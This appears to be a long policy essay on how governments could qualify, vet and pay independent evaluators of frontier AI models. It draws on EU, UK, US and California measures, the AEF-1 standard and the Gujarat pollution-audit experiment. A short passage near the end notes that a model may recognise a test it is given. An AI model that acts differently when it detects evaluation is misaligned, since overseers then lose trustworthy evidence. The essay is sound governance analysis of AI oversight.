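The European AI Office is working on a graded alternative to a yes-or-no decision. It oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Outside evaluators are important to how companies assess those risks under the code of practice.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what qualifications and independence external evaluators of general-purpose AI models should have. The AI Office selected 20 organisations, partly for their experience with high-quality evaluations, and experts from 19 attended on 15 July. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, the Office presented a proposal for scoring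 evaluators. It said they should have expertise in the relevant field, skill in evaluating models for systemic risk, and freedom from the AI company's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants were broadly positive but raised questions and concerns, including about how to score financial and management independence. The Office said its views might change.

A score has some advantages over a simple pass. An official could accept an evaluator with excellent technical skill and middling independence for one job, and insist on more independence for another. The Office should keep the scores separate, because if it added them together, an evaluator could make up for a serious conflict of interest with a long list of publications.

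The proposal covers organisations that conduct evaluations and assess risks under the code. Many also design tests, which would presumably help their scores, but a developer that only sells tests to others would have no obvious reason to seek a score. The AI Office would use the scheme, which is not a licence, when judging whether an AI company has complied with the law, so a company that hired a poorly qualified evaluator would risk having its evidence discounted.

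Under the code, a company that searches early for a qualified independent evaluator and fails to appoint one can go ahead without one. Criteria so strict that hardly anybody meets them could therefore also lead to fewer outside evaluations.

### Why Britain chose to start with people

The British government compared its options in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Its subject is the whole market for checking AI systems, of which tests of advanced models are a small part. It counted more than 524 companies in that market in 2024, worth about £1 billion, and projected growth to over £18.8 billion by 2035. (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, cited earlier, give a similar figure but put it at 2030.)

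The department could not tell how good these companies' services were. No UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certifications in AI assurance. The department also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

It considered three remedies:

| Route | What someone approves | Main attraction | Main doubt |
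|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | Individuals | Gives customers a sign of skill and workers a career path | Depends on training courses and agreed skills that barely exist |
| Process certification | Methods, such as a bias audit | Makes services more consistent | Slow, costly, and may imply agreement where there is none |
| Accreditation | Firms | A recognised mark, backed by international standards | Few suitable standards to assess firms against |

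The department decided that professionalisation had the most potential in the near term, and that the market was not yet mature enough for the other two. It planned to form a consortium of interested groups to work towards a profession and help develop a skills framework. Its model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for people who protect computer systems, but it thought that creating a regulated professional body might be premature.

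Its case against certifying methods drew on computer security. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms avoided the scheme because of the cost. If an AI test took a year to approve, the models it was designed for might no longer be in use.

The preference for certifying individuals makes sense for a market of hundreds of firms that do everything from data checks to legal reviews. It suits the public body less well, because the work it needs is specialised, a handful of organisations do much of it, and officials can examine those organisations directly. The department's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors need different mixtures of skills for different roles, and that there was no clear route into the work. A general certificate in AI assurance would be little evidence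 that its holder could design a test of an AI model's hacking ability.

The government that published the roadmap has left office, and accreditation of testing firms was still only a proposal in 2026, when Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommended it. The UKAS project on management systems is the market's closest equivalent to accreditation, and the roadmap describes such efforts as limited in scope.

### The White House accord: assessors without an admission rule

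On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether those controls worked, and have a committee of each company's board review the findings.

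Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore keep its promise by hiring specialists with deep access to its models, and another could keep the same promise by hiring an ordinary consultancy to read its policies for a fortnight. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from a rule that favoured accredited assessors. But her description of the gap is accurate, and she says that accreditation is only appropriate in some cases.

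*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and set dates in January for standards on their controls and for board reviews. If they keep to that timetable, each company will choose its auditor before the standards for the controls are due.

The accord covers people who check a company's controls. It sets no conditions on whoever designs the tests they use, which may well be the company itself. Officials who receive a report from these checkers should find out who designed each test, and treat the test as the company's own if they can't identify an outside designer.

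A public body could fill part of this gap without new legislation. It could publish a list of the minimum information it wants about any assessor whose report it reads, such as relevant past work, the tests used and who wrote them, and ties to the company being assessed. Companies could ignore the request, but officials could then say publicly that they had given the report little weight.

### Whether accreditation is premature

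Industry groups have argued that it makes no sense to approve auditors before anyone has agreed what a good audit is. In a joint letter against AB 1405, quoted by the California committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings, reported that a Chamber representative told legislators the bill was "premature" and that a registry without clear standards would create distrust.

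The argument is persuasive because assessors without a standard to assess against tend to reward what is easy to see, such as neat paperwork and famous employers. The British government had similar doubts, although it wanted the industry to grow and would not have been audited itself. Trade associations are less impartial, since their members would bear the cost and embarrassment of being audited.

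The same joint letter said that auditors should have certification confirming their expertise, yet its signatories oppose an early step towards identifying qualified auditors. The committee concluded that the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit was the main obstacle to requiring audits. Standards could then take a long time to appear, because few people will pay to develop them for work that nobody has to do. Supporters of AB 1405 called it a first step for that reason.

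In July, the Chamber objected more specifically that SB 813's seven commissioners could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI to set standards for all of them. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. The final law partly addressed this objection by dropping the commission and directing the agency to existing standards.

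TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that states would produce conflicting rules, and mentioned an Ohio proposal for IVOs and a pilot programme in Connecticut. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance made much the same complaint about both Californian laws, and that OpenAI supported them. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing frameworks where practicable, and to accept reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. This reduces duplication only if other states and countries do the same.

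The objection that such schemes are premature is a weak argument against registration, which needs no agreed measure of quality. For now, it seems to me a decisive argument against licensing the whole field, because officials would be forbidding work without a reliable way to tell who does it badly.

Accreditation falls in between, and the answer depends on its scope. Assessors can judge some work by its results even where no settled standard exists. For example, they could give applicants the design proficiency test suggested earlier, using a harmless skill and models of known ability. A developer that does well has shown competence. Nobody has tried this for AI, so a public body should begin with one or two narrow fields, such as written tests in chemistry, and publish how accredited and unaccredited developers fare when officials recheck their work.

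### Keeping the field open to newcomers

Strict requirements can also shut out good developers. In *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit argued that start-ups could bring better techniques and help the market keep up with the technology. It wanted requirements that start-ups could meet but that would still ensure quality and impartiality.

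A stricter assessment keeps out more weak developers but also fails more competent ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 developers apply for accreditation, of whom 12 are competent and 8 are weak. A moderate assessment that passes 90% of the competent applicants and 30% of the weak ones accredits, on average, 10.8 competent developers and 2.4 weak ones. About 82% of the accredited group is competent, compared with 60% of the applicants. A strict assessment that passes 60% of the competent applicants and 5% of the weak ones accredits an average of 7.2 and 0.4. About 95% of that group is competent, but nearly five competent developers fail.

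Those five can keep working and apply again under accreditation, but licensing would force them to stop, and some would close. The strict assessment might still be right for a test that could decide whether a company releases a dangerous model, where one bad result does great harm. It would be a poor choice for a new field where officials want many groups to try different methods.

Requirements for experience can shut out new developers, who cannot gain experience of official work until someone gives them some. A public body can accept other evidence, such as a published test that outsiders have replicated, or give a newcomer provisional status and recheck more of its early work. Approving developers for a narrow scope also helps, because three virologists and a programmer might pass an assessment for one kind of test even though they could never staff a general auditing firm.

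Established organisations often help write the rules for admission. The AI Office chose its workshop participants partly for their record in evaluations, and SB 813 has California's agency consult auditors, IVOs and AI companies as appropriate. Officials need these organisations' knowledge, but an established evaluator has reason to favour criteria it already meets, such as a minimum number of staff, and an AI company may favour evaluators it finds easy to work with. Officials can ask for evidence that each proposed criterion predicts better evaluations, and drop those that only describe the organisations they consulted.

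## Setting conflict-of-interest rules

A competent evaluator may still have a reason to prefer one result over another. Its staff might own shares in the company they are testing or hope to work there. Such ties are conflicts of interest even when they don't affect the results. Officials need rules about them because biased work can look much like honest work. For example, everything in a report may be true even if the testers spent two days trying to draw out a dangerous ability when they could have spent four.

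### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

Disclosure means that an evaluator tells officials, and usually the public, about a tie. It is easy and lets everyone keep working, but readers have to guess how much the tie mattered. Recusal removes the person with the tie from some or all of the work, while exclusion bars the whole organisation.

Recusal can be partial. Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) describes the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. An expert with a tie to a relevant company, including one that makes a competing product, can join a panel's discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, an evaluator who recently left an AI company could explain its software to the team but leave colleagues to choose the tasks, decide when to stop testing and write the conclusions.

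Recusal does nothing about a tie that affects everyone in an organisation, such as dependence on one large donor. The table lists the kinds of ties each remedy may suit.

| Tie | Disclosure is enough | The person should step aside | The organisation should stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Shares held through a broad fund | Shares in the tested company or a rival | The tested company or a rival controls the evaluator |
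| Other business | A small contract that has ended | Staff who worked on a recent contract | A large current contract with the tested company |
| Donors | A donor has a small stake in an AI company | Does not help | A donor with a large stake provides most of the money |
| Past jobs | A job that ended years ago | A job that ended recently | Nobody without a recent tie can lead the work |
| Job talks | An approach the person turned down | Any current talks or offer | The head of the evaluator is in talks and won't step aside |
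| Family and friends | Ordinary friendships, shared offices | A partner or sibling who works there or owns shares | The tie involves someone who controls the evaluator |
| Future access | The terms of access, including who can end it | Does not help | Would exclude nearly everyone, so change the terms |

### AEF-1, clause by clause

Evaluators have written some rules for themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. People from Transluce, METR and SecureBio, the three organisations that the Forum cites as early adopters, helped write AEF-1. These organisations know the work well, but they were helping to set the conditions for calling their own evaluations independent.

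AEF-1 applies to individual evaluations, so an organisation could meet it in one and fail it in the next. Much of the standard covers evaluators' working conditions. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its inner workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must control the scope, the methods and how they present the results, and be open about their methods.

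Section 2.2 requires that the system provider, the company whose AI is being tested, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". It excludes evaluations that break this condition from counting as independent.

Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Item 3 covers equity, including any stake a competitor of the provider holds in the evaluator. Under item 5, the evaluator states whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor, and repeats the answer in a checklist at the end of the document.

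These clauses cover only the evaluator and its staff, so a separate firm that designed the test and sold it to the evaluator would not have to declare anything. A public body that uses AEF-1 should have the test's designer fill in the same checklist, particularly if the designer also sells training data or software to AI companies.

### The letter on embedded evaluators

The Forum's September 2026 letter applies to evaluators that work inside AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum sets out five conditions there:

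1. Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts.
2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They can also speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding continues in those cases.
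5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

Under the first condition, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or pay it according to what it finds. The letter refers to "companies" in the plural, so its natural reading also rules out an evaluator owned by a competitor of the company being evaluated. In this respect it is stricter than section 2.2 of AEF-1.

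But the letter gives no threshold for "significant" business. If Apollo Research sold its monitoring tool to a company it was assessing, for example, it might lose a customer by writing a harsh report, and officials would have to decide how large a contract is too large. They could set the limit as a share of the evaluator's income. Any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but evaluators would at least know it before they signed a contract.

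The letter's signatories include the heads of Transluce and AVERI and a member of METR's policy staff, all signing in a personal capacity. Their organisations could gain work if companies embed more evaluators, so the letter's call for embedding deserves a close look. There is less reason to distrust its conditions on independence, because they would restrict the signatories' own organisations.

### Past jobs and job offers

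Bak-Coleman's most persuasive criticism is that AEF-1's employment question covers only the present. Someone who left the tested company last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals commonly set a look-back period, which is how long a past tie still counts. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

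Bak-Coleman gives three examples. The first is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which would have been correct. METR appears to have disclosed the talks to readers, since Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures in its report as his source, and the general duty in section 2.4 ought to cover such talks as well. The weakness is in the checklist, because an official who relied on it alone would have missed them.

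Disclosure alone is a poor remedy when an evaluator is discussing a job with the company whose AI they are evaluating, because they have a direct reason to please it. The conflict is also easy to avoid, since the evaluator can postpone the talks or hand the work to a colleague.

The other examples involve past work. A consultant who had advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. OpenAI had listed him as a contributor to its safety document for that model. A researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among others, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent job. Readers should be told about such ties, though they are less troubling than ongoing job talks. The consultant had worked on a different risk, and former employees know things about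 a company that outsiders would take months to learn.

Bak-Coleman's three examples show that evaluators can complete the AEF-1 checklist accurately and still leave out ties that medical journal editors would want to know about. The examples do not establish his claim that AEF-1 hides evaluations that are "clearly captured", because none shows that a tie changed a finding.

METR's policy states that accurate and impartial assessments are its "highest priority", and that it reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. After Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum in a post, people involved in the Forum referred him to AEF-1, and he wrote his second post about it. Neither reply explains why AEF-1's employment question has no look-back period, which could be added in one sentence.

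### Shares, and stakes held by competitors

Staff who own shares in an AI company can't always sell them. Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind (AXRP, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, 2024). She has said online that she could sell her OpenAI equity only occasionally, and that the company did not allow her to donate it or give it to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of it. A pledge like this removes most of the personal gain, but 20% of a fast-growing stake can still be a lot of money. When someone can't sell, a public body could still let their organisation do the evaluation, as long as that person takes no part in it.

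The evaluator itself may have an AI company as an investor. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR, for the first phase of its embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four credible, but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

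Goodfire announced in April 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, was among its investors. Bak-Coleman points out that section 2.2 of AEF-1 would allow this, because it bars control only by the company under test. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under section 2.4. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum's letter would probably allow the arrangement too, since a minority investor does not normally own or govern a company.

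An assessor with a tie to a competitor might be too harsh on OpenAI or pass on its secrets. OpenAI has good reason to guard against both, and it chose Goodfire when the investment was already public. The greater danger for the public is an assessor that is too lenient, which a rival's investment is unlikely to cause. It could do so if two AI companies each controlled the other's evaluator, because both could then expect lenient treatment. Bak-Coleman observes that AEF-1 does not rule this out. A sensible rule would bar AI companies from controlling evaluators and require evaluators to disclose the size of any smaller stakes, along with any board seats or information rights attached to them.

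Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as its evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture, but Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that the company also said pooled or government funding would be better.

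### Family, friends and donors

Bak-Coleman illustrates AEF-1's gaps with a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there, and then assesses the company. No specific question in the checklist would reveal this. A public body can close the gap by asking about partners, parents, siblings, children and anyone else in the household.

Friendship is harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges, who thinks METR is not meaningfully independent, notes that an accountant would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the company under audit.

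The accountants' rule is a reasonable basis for recusal. Excluding everyone with friends at an AI company would be impractical in a field this small, and embedding evaluators in companies will create more of these friendships. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and equipment in its offices. Evaluation organizations could rotate staff between companies so that nobody works with the same colleagues for years, and have someone who has not been embedded review the conclusions.

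Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes most of the Forum's twelve members as part of a network that grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose donors have funded much work on AI risk. He exempts a few members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports similar attacks by others.

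An evaluator's donors don't all have the same interests. A donor with shares in an AI company benefits from reassuring results, while one who gives because they fear a catastrophe may be more receptive to alarming ones. Some donors may have both interests. An evaluator often won't know what its donors own, so it could require large donors to declare their stakes in AI companies before it accepts a gift, and publish the declarations. Officials could read the evaluator's reports with both pressures in mind, and use a second evaluator with different donors for the most important tests.

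### The hope of future access

An evaluator that wants to test next year's model has a reason not to upset the company that controls it. Adan and colleagues cite research suggesting that researchers who depend on companies' computing and models feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings, even without explicit censorship. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this pressure. No disclosure form could, but evaluators can publish their terms of access to show how much power the company has.

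METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. Later that month, the Forum asked in a letter for "full editorial control", which is hard to reconcile with editing by the company, even if the evaluator approves the final version.

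Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's later assessment of research at the company. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said this could help other AI developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This disclosure was much better than silent editing, but outsiders still cannot check the main evidence.

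Better contracts would reduce the pressure. GovAI recommends agreeing on access to systems, information and staff before a review begins, so that a company can't cut off access after a worrying finding. It also warns that too much company control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine the evaluators' independence. The Forum's letter would limit redactions to a fixed period and to a short list of purposes, such as security and privacy.

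Adan and colleagues test for dependence by asking whether a provider can withdraw a resource at its own discretion. By this test, an evaluator has only partial control over free credits from an AI company and more control over a grant that lasts for an agreed period. Officials could borrow the test and also apply it to model access, by finding out who can end that access, for what reasons and with how much notice.

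### The duties in SB 813 and AB 1405

California's two laws put independence rules on people who audit AI companies, not on those who only design tests.

SB 813 leaves the details of conflict-of-interest rules to the state's Government Operations Agency, which must consider how well an applicant for IVO status manages its conflicts. Under the text published by GovBuddy, an IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. It must have no "operational or management dependence" on that company or its affiliates, a phrase that leaves out financial dependence. Under another clause, financial relationships must not affect the IVO's judgement, but the text sets no limit on how much of the IVO's income can come from one company.

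The law does not mention past jobs, job offers, family ties or stakes held by competitors, though the agency could cover them in its criteria. An IVO reports relevant changes in its funding only in its annual report, so officials might not hear of a large gift from an investor in an AI company for most of a year. Officials can consider conflicts that impair independence when deciding whether to suspend an IVO.

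AB 1405 has more specific rules about jobs. An early version would have barred auditors from accepting a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Legislators replaced both bans. According to the official summary published by CalMatters, auditors may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. They also may not conduct an audit if they have an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence or objectivity.

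| Situation | Early draft of AB 1405 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor left the company 6 months ago | Barred | Depends on the general test |
| Auditor left the company 18 months ago | Allowed | Depends on the general test |
| Auditor discusses a job during the audit | No specific rule | Barred |
| Auditor takes a job there 3 months after the audit | Barred | Allowed if the talks began after the audit |
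| Auditor's sister owns shares in the company | No specific rule | Depends on the general test |

The final law handles job talks better, and its general test can cover family and donors, which the 12-month bars could not. But it is less predictable, because auditors judge their own ties first and may be too lenient. It also lets a company hire an auditor soon after a favourable report, and the ban on job talks offers little protection if both sides understand that an offer will follow.

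The agency can adopt regulations under the law. It could publish examples of ties that would normally fail the general test, including a job with the company in the previous year.

### How many people strict rules would exclude

Tight rules could exclude many of the few people able to do the work. There seems to be no published count of AI evaluators, or of how many move to and from AI companies. The examples above show people moving from companies to evaluators and at least one person considering the reverse, but they don't show how common such moves are, because Bak-Coleman chose most of them to make a point.

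The available staffing figures cover single projects. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work inside Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. On a team of six, recusing one person removes a sixth of the staff and possibly the only person who understands a particular system.

The number of evaluators a rule excludes depends on how long it applies to each person and how many companies it covers. Suppose there are 100 qualified evaluators. Each year, ten more arrive from AI companies, two from each of five companies, and ten who came earlier or from elsewhere retire. A rule that bars recent arrivals from evaluating any AI company for 12 months would exclude 10 people at any time. With PNAS's 48-month period, it would exclude 40. If the rule barred them only from evaluating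 their former employer, each evaluation would lose 2 people with the 12-month period and 8 with the 48-month period.

A public body can therefore set a fairly long look-back period if it applies only to the former employer. Requiring one or two years of recusal, and disclosure for longer, would lose the body few people. Former colleagues can still answer the team's questions, as they can on the heart associations' panels.

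A bar on joining a developer after evaluating it has greater drawbacks. Under a rule like the one in an early draft of AB 1405, the evaluators who worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could not have joined Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI for a year. Some people would accept that in return for higher pay or more interesting work, but others might never become evaluators. Governments could reasonably begin with a shorter bar for the people who lead an evaluation and sign its conclusions, and record how many candidates turn down the work because of it.

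Sometimes the only person with a necessary skill will have a serious conflict. The public body could grant a written exception for one evaluation and publish the reason. It could also have someone without the conflict regrade a sample of the answers and review the decision to stop testing. If it keeps granting exceptions for the same skill, that is good evidence that it should pay to train more people in that skill.

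## Appointing and paying evaluators so that accuracy is rewarded

An evaluator with no shares, job offers or relatives at an AI company may still depend on that company for income. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. A public body can change who appoints evaluators, who pays them, and what they lose if their work turns out to be wrong. The best evidence that such changes make auditors more honest comes from factories in India.

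### Why leniency pays

Suppose an AI company pays an evaluator $500,000 to test each new model and releases four models a year. If the evaluator reports that a model gives real help with cyberattacks, the company may have to delay the release. It can then hire someone else for the next model, which would cost the evaluator up to $2 million a year. A milder report would protect that income, and any risks it missed may never be noticed.

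Companies can also shop around for an evaluator who will ask for little and judge generously. Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" in its June policy framework and treats it as a risk governments should guard against.

A company can shop for a favorable result even when every evaluation developer is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and the company privately tries five tests, each with a 20% chance of missing it. If the tests fail independently, the chance that at least one misses the ability is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The company could then publish that result and withhold the other four. A public body can make this harder by requiring companies to report each outside evaluator they engage and each outside test they plan to run, before anyone knows the results.

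Credit ratings provide some evidence that this kind of pressure affects judgement. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

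A company that volunteers for an evaluation usually wants people to believe the result, so it has some reason to avoid an evaluator with a reputation for leniency. That reason weakens once a law requires an evaluation, because the company then mainly needs to pass. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may be a stronger check in markets with few auditors, but they think recent American history shows it is not enough without a regulator.

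### How the Gujarat experiment worked

Gujarat is a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its High Court has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney smoke.

The scheme already had safeguards. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, and they could lose it for false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The low price was one sign of this, since factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about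 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random to enter the new system for 2009 and 2010, and the rest kept hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept it.
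2. **A fixed fee from a common pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per factory whatever they reported. This was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges returned to a random 20% of the sites, without warning, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Half of these visits took place within 10 days of the audit.
4. **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

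Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked some factories still audited under the old system. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with back-check results in both groups.

### What happened to false reports and pollution

Under the old system, auditors often made up results that just met the legal limit. For fine particles in smoke, they reported that 93% of factories met the limit and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as meeting the standard.

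The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year, and they reported more violations where the researchers had assigned and paid them than where the factory had. The improvement was therefore not just a result of better auditors moving to the new system.

Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of smoke readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

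The factories also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) lower in the new system. This result is less certain than the one on false reports. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

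The regulator's use of penalties explains this pattern. It rarely used its harshest penalties on factories slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it warned of closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time. Honest reports changed behaviour where they led to a serious penalty. Accurate AI evaluations may likewise change little if officials can't act on them.

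Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300. They also warn that two years is a short time and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

The new system combined an assigned auditor, a pooled fee and the chance of a back-check for every factory. The sample was too small to test each part separately, so the experiment shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed.

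The results offer some clues about the separate effects of the bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. That suggests the bonus helped, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after a surprise back-check at one of their factories, which suggests that back-checks have some effect by themselves.

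The parts would probably also work poorly alone, so a public body that adopts only the cheapest one should not expect the 80% reduction. If auditors receive a generous fixed fee but nobody checks them, they can keep the money and invent the readings. If officials check auditors but factories still choose them, auditors can still win business by being lenient. And if officials assign auditors at random but let the fee fall below the cost of honest work, auditors will cut corners.

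Under the old system, Gujarat barred factories from keeping the same auditor for more than three years, but auditors still falsified a large share of readings because each factory could choose the next one.

### What AI evaluation lacks

In Gujarat, a back-checker could test the same smokestack with the same kind of instrument a few days later. Officials can repeat parts of an AI evaluation, such as the grading, but they have no accepted way to measure how much a model would help a terrorist. If a back-check disagrees with the original evaluation on that question, the back-check may be wrong. Paying for accuracy is therefore risky for the most important results, because evaluators might learn to predict the checker's answer instead of looking for the right one.

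A public body could still pay for the parts of the work it can check, perhaps with a bonus for evaluators whose grades match those of experts who regrade a sample, whose logs are complete, and whose results are the same on a rerun. It should avoid paying for each danger found, which would reward false alarms. Gujarat's ranking, which pays the top half of audit firms more, would also suit AI poorly. It makes sense with 34 firms, but with four evaluators it would pay two of them less even if all four did excellent work. A bonus for every evaluator that meets a fixed standard would be fairer.

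Pollution auditors worked from a list of pollutants and a report format set by the regulator, so they did not design their own tests. In AI, whoever designs the test can make it easy, so assigning an evaluator at random does little good if the company then chooses the test. The public body would also have to approve the test or assign the test's developer separately.

Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution-control equipment just for the day. An AI company has a similar opportunity if it knows which test is coming, and the model may recognise the test. The Gujarat reforms did not address that problem.

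AI also has far fewer companies and evaluators, which makes it hard to repeat the Gujarat experiment. A trial of random assignment would need roughly 40 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of seriously misleading evaluations from 29% to 6%, about the size of the change in Gujarat. At ten evaluations a year, the trial would take eight years. Governments will have to act on the Indian evidence and on reasoning, and they could pool their results to learn faster.

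### How large a penalty needs to be

The reasoning behind back-checks can be written as a simple calculation. Let G be what an evaluator gains from a lenient report, p the chance of getting caught, and F the penalty. If the evaluator cares only about money, leniency stops paying when p × F is greater than G, which is the same as F being greater than G ÷ p.

Suppose an evaluator would gain $1 million in future contracts by being lenient. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $1 million ÷ 0.1, or $10 million, to deter this. With a 30% chance, it has to exceed about $3.3 million. These figures assume that the evaluator keeps the $1 million even when caught. If it would lose the contracts when caught, the thresholds fall to $9 million and about $2.3 million.

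The chance of detecting a lenient evaluation, p, is lower than the chance of rechecking it. If officials recheck 20% of evaluations, as in Gujarat, and a recheck exposes a lenient one half the time, p is only 10%. Improving rechecks can therefore deter leniency, just as doing more of them can.

A $10 million penalty would do little to deter most evaluators, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. A firm with $2 million in assets and a 10% chance of being caught would still profit from any leniency that earned it more than $200,000. Losing official recognition would add to the penalty, but only for firms that expect plenty of future work. Very large fines would also scare off honest evaluators who worry about being punished for a mistake.

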